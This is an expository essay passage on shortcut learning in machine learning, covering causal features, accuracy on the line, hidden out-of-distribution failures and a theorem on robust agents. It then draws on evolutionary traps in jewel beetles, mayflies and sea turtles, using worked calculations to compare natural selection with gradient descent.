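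They also suggest a reason why using all the features worked so well. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in both. Then the most accurate rule based on all the features is the same in both domains, and a developer only has to approximate it as closely as possible.

### Unstable causes and stable effects

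Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the results depended on which features had changed between domains. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where using all the features helped most. Nastl and Hardt had charted each feature's concept shift, the change between domains in how it relates to the outcome. Many of the features with the largest shifts were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features had hardly shifted.

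A true causal mechanism should not change between domains, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels were wrong or unmeasured variables had distorted the relations. Being born abroad, for instance, might be associated with high incomes in one region and low incomes in another, depending on who moves there and why. An effect can also predict more reliably than a cause. Doctors diagnose illnesses from symptoms, which a model restricted to the causes of an illness would have to ignore.

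Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed numbers, and the noise has a variance of 1. The number s controls the concept shift. In training, s = 1. They fitted one linear model to x alone and another to x and r together, then tested both. The model with all the features did better at s = 1, where nothing had changed. The causal model did better at s = −1, where the relation between r and y had reversed.

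The errors are easy to calculate if r is a single feature, x and r are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. With enough training data, the model with all the features learns the weights a and b. Its prediction in a new domain is off by (1 − s)·b·r plus noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²b². The causal model omits r, so its error is 1 + s²b². The table gives both errors for b = 1.

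| s in the new domain | Error with all features | Error with the causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The two models perform equally well at s = ½, whatever the value of b, much as the grass and shape rules did at 90% agreement. The non-causal feature therefore still helps after losing almost half of its training strength. A complete reversal (s = −1) adds three times as much error as the feature removes when nothing changes (s = 1). Even so, if every new domain has either s = 1 or s = −1, using the feature lowers average error as long as fewer than a quarter of them are reversed.

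If the effect of x instead changes from a to a′, both errors grow by (a − a′)². The model with all the features keeps its advantage because r is still predictive. This resembles what Machlanski and colleagues found in the income data, where some supposedly causal features shifted and many others did not.

The arithmetic would be the same if r were a cause of y whose effect reversed in the new domain, so the result doesn't depend on r being non-causal. The simulation shows that a model should avoid features whose relation to the outcome will change a lot. The label "causal" is useful only if it helps identify features whose relation to the outcome will stay fairly stable.

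The two papers therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Machlanski and colleagues fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether the causal features were stable before using them. But a developer with enough data from different domains to check this could choose the stable features without knowing which are causes. Causal knowledge is more valuable when a developer has to predict which relations will still hold after a future change.

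### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 Miller, Taori and colleagues reported a pattern that also seemed to make shortcuts less worrying. When they compared many models on the same pair of datasets, those that were more accurate in distribution were nearly always more accurate out of distribution too. The pattern is called accuracy on the line because plotting one accuracy against the other gives points close to a straight line. Harmful shortcuts should raise accuracy in distribution and lower it out of distribution, so many took the pattern as evidence that such shortcuts are rare in practice.

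The line is straight only after a transformation. For some slope k and a small tolerance ε, every model has to satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − k·Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If k = 2 and ε = 0, a model that scores 84% in distribution scores 69% out of distribution, and one that scores 98% scores 84%. Models can therefore show accuracy on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy between the two datasets, because the term concerns only the order of the models and the spacing between them.

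In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found exceptions on several real datasets. They argued that earlier studies had missed them partly by comparing too narrow a range of models.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make the broader objection that most of the standard test sets cannot reveal a shortcut, because the spurious correlation never changes in a way that does harm. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes one such condition, which is that the non-causal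 correlation has to reverse outside the training distribution or become sufficiently weak there relative to the noise.

The simulated equation shows why a reversal breaks the line. Suppose several models use x correctly but give r different weights w, from 0 to 1, with b = 1. Their error in distribution is 1 + (1 − w)², which falls from 2 to 1 as w rises. If s = 1 in the new domain, their error there is the same. If s = −1, it is 1 + (1 + w)², which rises from 2 to 5, so the model with the lowest error in distribution has the highest error out of distribution.

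Models also differ in how well they use the causal cue, and using it better raises both accuracies. If this is the main difference among the models, the accuracies can still rise together when s = −1. The pattern therefore depends on the models being compared as well as the data, which may be why Teney and colleagues found more exceptions with a more varied set of models.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a similar collection. Most showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such a test can miss. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube may do well at a second hospital where most X-rays also come from treated patients, but still miss undiagnosed patients.

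Models do fail, as expected, when a test reverses the correlation. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) used coloured digits, with a test domain where the colour pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time. Models that were accurate in the domains where colour helped did poorly in this test domain. Adding a training domain where colour helped less reliably did not close the gap, but adding one where it usually misled made accuracy much more even across domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes similar results on clinical data with an artificial spurious correlation added. When the correlation was extreme in training and flipped in the test, models trained the standard way did worse than chance. Special methods helped significantly only in such extreme cases, and even then they did much worse than a model trained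 on data without the added correlation.

Whether the standard benchmarks are "misspecified" depends on what they are used to measure. They are poor tests of whether a model relies on a shortcut. But if their shifts resemble those in real use, they may still be good evidence that relying on the shortcut does little harm on average. Researchers who kept only the test sets with reversals would learn how badly shortcuts can fail, but not how often.

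### Looking inside the average

A cue that helps on average can still hurt in particular cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases within the standard test sets. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset (up to 4,200) and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that, across models, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples is as negative as possible.

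A search like this could find a subset whose correlation holds only for the models used in the search, so the researchers measured the final correlations on other models. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest inverted subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, disease or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
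| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The animal pictures are from the camera traps of Beery and colleagues, with three locations for training and a fourth for testing. The correlation was 0.89 on all the pictures from the fourth location and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The pictures left out, such as those of bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, were more like the training data.

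Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method does more than pick out hard cases. The results also held, though less strongly, when the researchers searched with some families of network and measured the correlation on others.

A large inverted subset need not mean a large drop in accuracy, though. The correlation measures how consistently better models do worse on the subset, not how much worse. Removing the 23% of X-rays on which better models gain the most could leave a slight downward trend in average accuracy on the rest, even if accuracy on most of them hardly changes. The abstract's "sometimes over half" also applies to only one of the seven test sets.

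An inverted subset doesn't identify the cause of the errors either. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. The test on the hardest examples counts against this explanation but can't exclude it, because nearly every model gets those examples wrong and better models can hardly do worse. The X-ray subset differed modestly from the whole test set. For example, 68% of the subset had a particular group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole set. AI models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked them what distinguished the image subsets.

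Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different kinds of examples, and in the conference version that it "can be" one. The evidence better supports "can be". It gives developers good reason to look beyond the average, especially when the overlooked examples are patients, but it doesn't show that the average is wrong.

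### A theorem about agents that adapt to every intervention

The studies so far compare predictors on the shifts present in a dataset. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that does well under a very large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model describes which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities.

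In their setting, the agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from the observations. Regret, as in the maze games, is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, measured here in expected utility.

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. The theorem uses local interventions, in which the new value depends only on the variable's own old value. Examples include setting a variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, and swapping its yes and no values. A mixture of interventions applies each one with some probability. The agent knows which mixture is in force but cannot practise under it.

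Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all tasks of this kind, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. If δ = 0, the model is exact. For small δ, the bound on the errors in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

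The proof assumes that an observer can question the agent. In an invented example, an agent has to guess whether a lawn is wet without seeing it, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The observer wants to find out from the agent's guesses alone whether a sprinkler makes the lawn wet.

Suppose that when someone forces the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet with a probability of 0.8. The guess "wet" then scores 0.8 on average and "dry" scores 0.2, an advantage of 0.6 for "wet". A second intervention dries the lawn completely, which gives "dry" an advantage of 1. The observer tells the agent that the first intervention will happen with probability q and the second one otherwise. The average advantage of guessing "wet" is

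0.6q − (1 − q)

which is zero at q = 0.625. An agent with no regret guesses "dry" below this value and "wet" above it. By trying many values of q, the observer finds the switching point and works backwards. If p is the unknown probability that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is on, the agent switches where q(2p − 1) = 1 − q. This gives p = 1/(2q), or 0.8.

The observer then repeats the procedure with the sprinkler forced off, using an intervention that soaks the lawn as the alternative. If the probability of a wet lawn turns out to be 0.3, the sprinkler must affect the lawn, because forcing it on or off changes the probability. If the two were correlated only because of a third factor, forcing the sprinkler would make no difference.

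If the sprinkler runs for a fraction f of the time and nothing else affects both it and the lawn, the lawn is wet with probability 0.3 + 0.5f, so the observer can also recover f from the agent's guesses. The general proof continues in this way from the causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. An agent with a little regret may switch guesses slightly too early or too late, which makes the recovered probabilities slightly wrong.

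Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They confirmed on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables that their procedure could recover causal structure from an agent's decisions.

Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model, so an observer could extract the model from them. The agent need not store the model as a diagram or reason with it. A huge table listing the best decision for every mixture of interventions would also satisfy the theorem.

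### The shifts an agent never meets

The theorem implies that an agent without an approximate causal model must exceed the regret bound under at least one intervention in the set, but the agent may never encounter that intervention. Clever Hans failed when Pfungst held back the movements the horse relied on, which von Osten never did in his lessons.

Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore compatible with the theorem. Their models were tested on natural differences between groups of people, which are a tiny fraction of all possible interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned only part of the causal structure. If an environment varies only one relation, an agent can presumably do well by learning how that relation works.

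The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the variables that matter to its utility. Such tasks include most classification and prediction, but not steering a vehicle or playing a game. Richens and Everitt chose this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that others can remove it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. But an ordinary image classifier isn't told when the cows in its images are on beaches instead of in pastures. Unless it can infer the shift from its input, it has to apply the same rule everywhere. No fixed rule can be the best one in every environment, because the theorem assumes that different environments call for different decisions.

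Richens and Everitt's set of shifts also excludes changes in how people select cases for a dataset, which cause many of the shortcuts in photographs and X-rays. The theorem doesn't guarantee low regret even for an agent that knows how dataset builders usually introduce such cues.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a learner that sees pairs of a feature and a label. However many pairs it sees, it generally can't tell from them which causes the other. An agent would need to know this to handle interventions on both, so it can't be sure of low regret without further assumptions or data from changed environments.

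In 2025 Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions change their environment. An agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions, and an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need such a model.

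## Natural selection and animals that follow reliable cues

Natural selection has acted on animals' decisions for hundreds of millions of years, so one might expect it to have removed most shortcuts by now. This would follow from three premises: an animal that ignores causal structure makes errors, those errors reduce its fitness (surviving offspring), and traits that reduce fitness disappear.

The second step holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a mayfly that relies on one cue lays her eggs in water with probability q, and eggs laid anywhere else die. A mutant also checks for water in some other way and is never wrong, but checking takes time and energy and costs her a fraction c of her eggs. The mutant leaves more offspring only if

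1 − q > c

Suppose a mutant that checks for water loses 2% of its eggs by checking. If the cue fails once in a thousand times, the cue-follower keeps 999 of every thousand eggs and the mutant keeps 980, so selection removes the mutant. If the cue fails 40% of the time, the cue-follower keeps only 600, and selection removes it instead. This is the condition for punishing the grass rule, except that here the better alternative also loses some eggs. Selection can remove cue-followers only if some mayflies in the population can check for water. Otherwise, cue-followers lose eggs but no rival replaces them.

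An advantage can be too small for natural selection to favor reliably. In a population of N breeding animals, chance outweighs fitness differences much smaller than about 1/(2N). In a population of ten thousand, a variant that raises fitness by one part in a million is therefore hardly more likely to spread than one that has no effect on fitness.

### Evolutionary traps

When people alter an environment, a cue that animals evolved to follow can suddenly become unreliable, and responding to it can then reduce their survival or reproduction. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an evolutionary trap, or more specifically an ecological trap when the animal is choosing a habitat.

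*Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) developed the idea further, and later definitions that cite both papers emphasise preference. According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the worst cases prefer the option that gives them the lowest fitness. A fish that stays in a polluted lake because it has nowhere else to go isn't in a trap in this sense. By contrast, a Cuban tree frog that tries to eat a glowing Christmas light, an example from National Geographic (2013), is responding to a misleading cue.

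### Jewel beetles and beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of the species are large, shiny and golden brown, with small dimples on their wing covers. The bottles were also shiny and golden brown, and bumps near the base reflected light much as the dimples do.

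A female beetle's colour and shine result from her being a female of the species, and presumably little else in the beetles' surroundings looked similar before people threw bottles from cars. Size was also a useful cue. Gwynne explains in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that larger females carry more eggs, so males evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find.

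To test the attraction, the two biologists set four stubby beer bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their finding that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes and that six males mounted the bottles in all. The males stayed until the researchers removed them. The researchers had earlier found one male that held on while ants bit his genitals. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*.

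The test was small and had no live female for comparison, so it shows that males accept bottles but not that they prefer them. It also didn't vary the colour and the bumps separately. Bellamy and Weir later separated the western beetles from the species Gwynne and Rentz had named, in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879* (2008). According to the entry for the western species, other objects with a similar texture and colour also seem to attract the males.

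Gwynne attributes the males' carelessness to how little energy they need to produce sperm. If mating with the wrong object wastes only a little time, a male that inspects every female closely gains almost nothing and may lose her to a faster rival. Ants and abundant bottles make mistakes more harmful, but nobody had measured the effect on the beetles' numbers when the paper won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2011. The popular story that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles is unconfirmed. Gwynne wrote to the brewing company and never got an answer.

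### Mayflies on asphalt

A female mayfly lives only briefly as an adult and must lay her 6,000 to 9,000 eggs in water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, studied six species at a creek near Budapest, where every year females laid their eggs on the road beside the water and all of those eggs died.

The cue is polarised light. Light that reflects off smooth water vibrates mostly horizontally. Few dry surfaces near a creek polarised light this way before people built roads, though natural tar pits did and probably trapped water insects because of it.

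On clear evenings, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road, changing their order at random, and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. The table shows the totals from their 24 counts of one species on 11 May 1997.

| Surface | Brightness relative to foil | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
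| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black plastic and the black cloth were equally warm and about equally dark, so neither temperature nor darkness can explain the difference. When the researchers held the plastic upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies ignored it. When they moved it slowly while keeping it level, the swarm followed.

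The road may attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does. Some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarised, which partly cancels the horizontal polarisation of the reflected light, and ripples disturb the pattern further. Dark, smooth asphalt has neither effect. The road also has open sky above it, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth prolongs their activity by about 15 minutes. But Kriska and colleagues didn't count landings on the road and the creek side by side, so the comparison rests mainly on their light measurements.

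Some other water insects make a second check after landing and leave if the surface is unsuitable. Kriska and colleagues saw no such behaviour in their mayflies, perhaps because the strong visual cue overrode any others. A mayfly near a creek without a road would have gained little from checking.

### Turtle hatchlings and lamps

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl straight to the water. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) describes this behaviour as innate. The hatchlings move towards the brightest part of the horizon and away from dark shapes.

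This rule works on a natural beach because the sea has an open horizon and the land has dunes or plants. *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* (Witherington, 2022) explains why it works even when a full moon is over the land. The moon is higher than the horizon the hatchlings respond to, and the atmosphere spreads its light, which brightens other directions too. A nearby lamp looks very bright but leaves other directions dark.

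Tuxbury and Salmon (2005), in *Competitive interactions between artificial lighting and natural cues during seafinding*, put artificial and natural cues in conflict in a laboratory arena. An artificial light drew turtle hatchlings towards "land", while a dark silhouette like that of a dune directed them towards the "sea". The light disrupted their crawl when the silhouette was low but not when it was high. When the experimenters made the light appear dimmer, even a low silhouette was enough to direct the hatchlings towards the "sea".

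Artificial light still attracts turtle hatchlings after they enter the water. Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, tracked 40 hatchlings off a remote Australian beach, half of them while a 400-watt lamp shone from a boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it, and hatchlings spent 23% longer in the shallows, where many predators hunt them. Hatchlings at sea can also orient by waves and by the Earth's magnetic field, but most still headed for the lamp.

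*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) shows how often the cue fails on a developed coast. The study examined 1,048 Florida nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36%), at least five hatchlings went the wrong way. About 39% of the disoriented hatchlings still reached the water. The survey had no unlit beach for comparison, but disorientation was more common on nights with less moonlight, when lamps stand out more.

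These three cases show that selection can leave animals dependent on a cue that fails badly when conditions change. They don't show how common this dependence is, because biologists are more likely to notice a beetle on a bottle than an animal that adjusts to a new object.

### When the test disappears

A lineage that once evolved a better rule can also lose it. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) define relaxed selection as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had helped maintain a trait. One example is the loss of armour in sticklebacks, small fish whose marine ancestors had rows of bony plates.

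A trait disappears faster the more it reduces an animal's number of offspring. Suppose an ability no longer has any use, and one animal in ten thousand lacks it. If having the ability reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1%, animals without it will make up half the population after about 900 generations. If the ability has no effect on the number of offspring, only mutation and chance can remove it. If mutations disable it in one birth per 100,000, half the population would still have it after about 69,000 generations.

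In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave report that bacteria with no use for swimming gradually lost the ability, at rates that varied between environments. They had expected the rates to vary because an unused trait reduces fitness more in some conditions than in others. Lahti and colleagues therefore find it harder to predict how a trait will change when selection ends than when it begins. Strong new selection often makes the direction of change predictable, but after selection ends, a trait may disappear quickly, decay slowly or show no visible change.

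Behaviours that have lost their function often persist after related physical traits have decayed, according to a review by Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey. The village weaver, an African bird, rejects cuckoo eggs laid in its nest. The eggs in each clutch look alike but differ from those of other females, which makes a foreign egg easier to spot. In 2006 David Lahti tested weavers descended from birds that people had taken to islands without egg-mimicking cuckoos. They rejected fewer foreign eggs, but only because their own eggs had become less distinctive. Their ability to tell eggs apart had not measurably declined.

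An animal's abilities therefore partly reflect past selection. It may keep a skill that no longer helps it survive or reproduce, or lack one that its ancestors had.

### Deceivers and many cues

The filter argument is more convincing where cues fail often. Kim Sterelny argues in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that other organisms cause these failures. Asphalt gains nothing by looking like water, but a predator gains by looking harmless, and a cuckoo gains by laying an egg that resembles its host's. If an animal identifies something by a single cue, a deceiver only has to copy that cue. Sterelny concludes that hostile environments favour what he calls robust tracking, the ability to track one thing by several cues.

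If three cues are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote among them is right 97.2% of the time. A deceiver that copies all three removes this advantage over a single cue, so selection can keep favoring added or changed cues in both the deceiver and the animal it deceives.

Deception by the African cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests, has apparently led its hosts to evolve a rule for judging eggs that uses many cues and relies on the most informative ones. In 2010 Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens put foreign eggs into the hosts' nests. Whether the hosts rejected an egg depended on its colour and on several features of its markings. These were the traits in which the parasite's eggs differed most from the hosts' own.

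The turtle experiments also partly support Sterelny. A high silhouette kept hatchlings from following a misleading light, so a second cue helped when it was strong enough. But an extra cue is no use to an animal that doesn't require the cues to agree. Bellamy and Weir report a colleague's view that female jewel beetles attract males by scent. If so, the males mounted the bottles even though the scent was missing.

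### Variable environments and flexible behaviour

Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) proposes that the function of cognition is to help an animal deal with a complex environment, meaning one that can be in many different states. One of its examples is a response that doesn't require a brain. Certain bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies, grow spines when they detect a chemical from predatory sea slugs. The spines protect the colony, but growing them all the time would waste resources.

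A simple version of the calculation shows when flexibility pays. Suppose one behaviour is right in a fraction p of situations and another is right in the rest. An animal that always does the more often successful thing is right max(p, 1 − p) of the time. A flexible animal follows a cue that is right at rate r, at a cost c measured in the same units. Flexibility pays if

r − c > max(p, 1 − p)

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the flexible animal scores 0.85. A fixed behaviour scores 0.5 when the two situations are equally common and 0.95 when one of them makes up 95% of cases, so flexibility is better only in the first case. Flexibility also has no advantage when the cue is little better than chance.

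Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested a similar prediction in 2009 by breeding fruit flies for 30 generations under different patterns of change. They varied how predictable the best choice was and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated it. Some patterns favoured learning and others selected against it, so change alone is not enough for selection to favour learning.

Godfrey-Smith likewise argues that cognition in general is useful when conditions that matter to the animal vary but their relation to something it can detect is stable. This is better evidence that selection filters out rigid behaviour than that it filters out shortcuts. A reliable non-causal cue meets his condition, as polarised light over the creek did. Selection would favour sensitivity to causes only if the relation between the cue and what it stands for also varied, and the animal had some way to detect the change.

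### Whether many cues amount to understanding

A rule that combines many cues can still be a shortcut. BERT combined several weak word cues to choose between arguments it did not understand. Reed warblers reject many odd-looking eggs, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than themselves. If they understood what a cuckoo does to their brood, the chick should alarm them at least as much as the egg.

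Raising a cuckoo greatly reduces a host's breeding success, but learning to recognise chicks could reduce it further, which may be why selection hasn't corrected the error. Arnon Lotem made this argument in 1993. A cuckoo chick throws the host's eggs out of the nest, so a bird whose first brood was parasitised would learn the cuckoo's appearance as that of its own young. It would then reject its real chicks in later years.

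A more direct test of causal understanding is whether an animal distinguishes seeing an event from producing it. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if the light had caused both. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked for food less often, which is right if the lever press, rather than the light, caused the tone. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) offered a simpler explanation, that pressing the lever kept the rats from visiting the food tray.

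Even on the generous reading, the rats have only one small causal model, for one task. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an agent must have a causal model if it does well under a very wide range of interventions, but no animal has faced all of those. Many cues protect an animal against the deceptions and changes its ancestors met, which may be most of the protection it needs.

### How far the parallel with gradient descent goes

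Natural selection and gradient descent both reward behaviour according to its outcome. A mayfly's eggs survive if they land in water, whatever cue led her there. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans got his carrot if he stopped tapping at the right number, however he knew when to stop. Neither process can therefore favour a causal rule over a cue that has never failed, unless the causal rule takes fewer resources to use.

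But resource use affects natural selection and training differently. An animal's nervous system requires food and time, and in 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found that the larvae of fruit flies bred for better learning competed less well when food was short. In ordinary training, a network's size is fixed in advance and the loss doesn't penalize more complicated rules, although gradient descent tends to find simple cues first anyway. Natural selection may therefore keep a shortcut that uses fewer resources even when a better rule is already present in the population.

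A population also contains many variants at once, while gradient descent usually improves a single network in small steps. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for each step, whereas mutations occur whether or not they are useful. The advantage of a varied population is that a rule with no current use may survive in a few individuals and spread when conditions change.

Selection also continues after the change, whereas developers often stop training a network before people use it. Cane toads, which people introduced to Australia, poison many snakes that eat them. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that black snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat toads, and better able to survive the poison, than black snakes from areas without them. The researchers couldn't teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, which suggests that the avoidance was inherited.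 Selection may only have attached a new response to the smell or appearance of a toad, without giving the snakes any understanding of poison.

Learning can also help an animal escape an evolutionary trap, if the animal survives its first mistake. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that animals often respond to something new as they would to something familiar. A bird that spits out a bad-tasting insect can avoid that kind of insect next time, but a mayfly that has laid all her eggs on a road has none left to lay elsewhere.

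Evolution can also be too slow to save a population. Suppose a road cuts the average number of surviving daughters per cue-following mayfly from 1 to 0.6, while the rare females that check for water average 0.98. If 10 females in 100,000 check, they will outnumber the cue-followers after 19 generations, but by then only about 7 checkers and 6 cue-followers will be left. Less crowding might let more of their young survive, but a bad season could wipe out the population first. A population that started with 10 million females in the same proportions would still have nearly 700 checkers after 19 generations.

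Schlaepfer and colleagues describe the same danger, that a population may fall below a critical size before it adapts. According to the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, this is more likely when an existing habitat gets worse than when people add a new and misleading one. The model also suggests that rapid evolution has considerable potential to save a population. If a population goes extinct before it adapts, its shortcut disappears without being replaced by a better rule.
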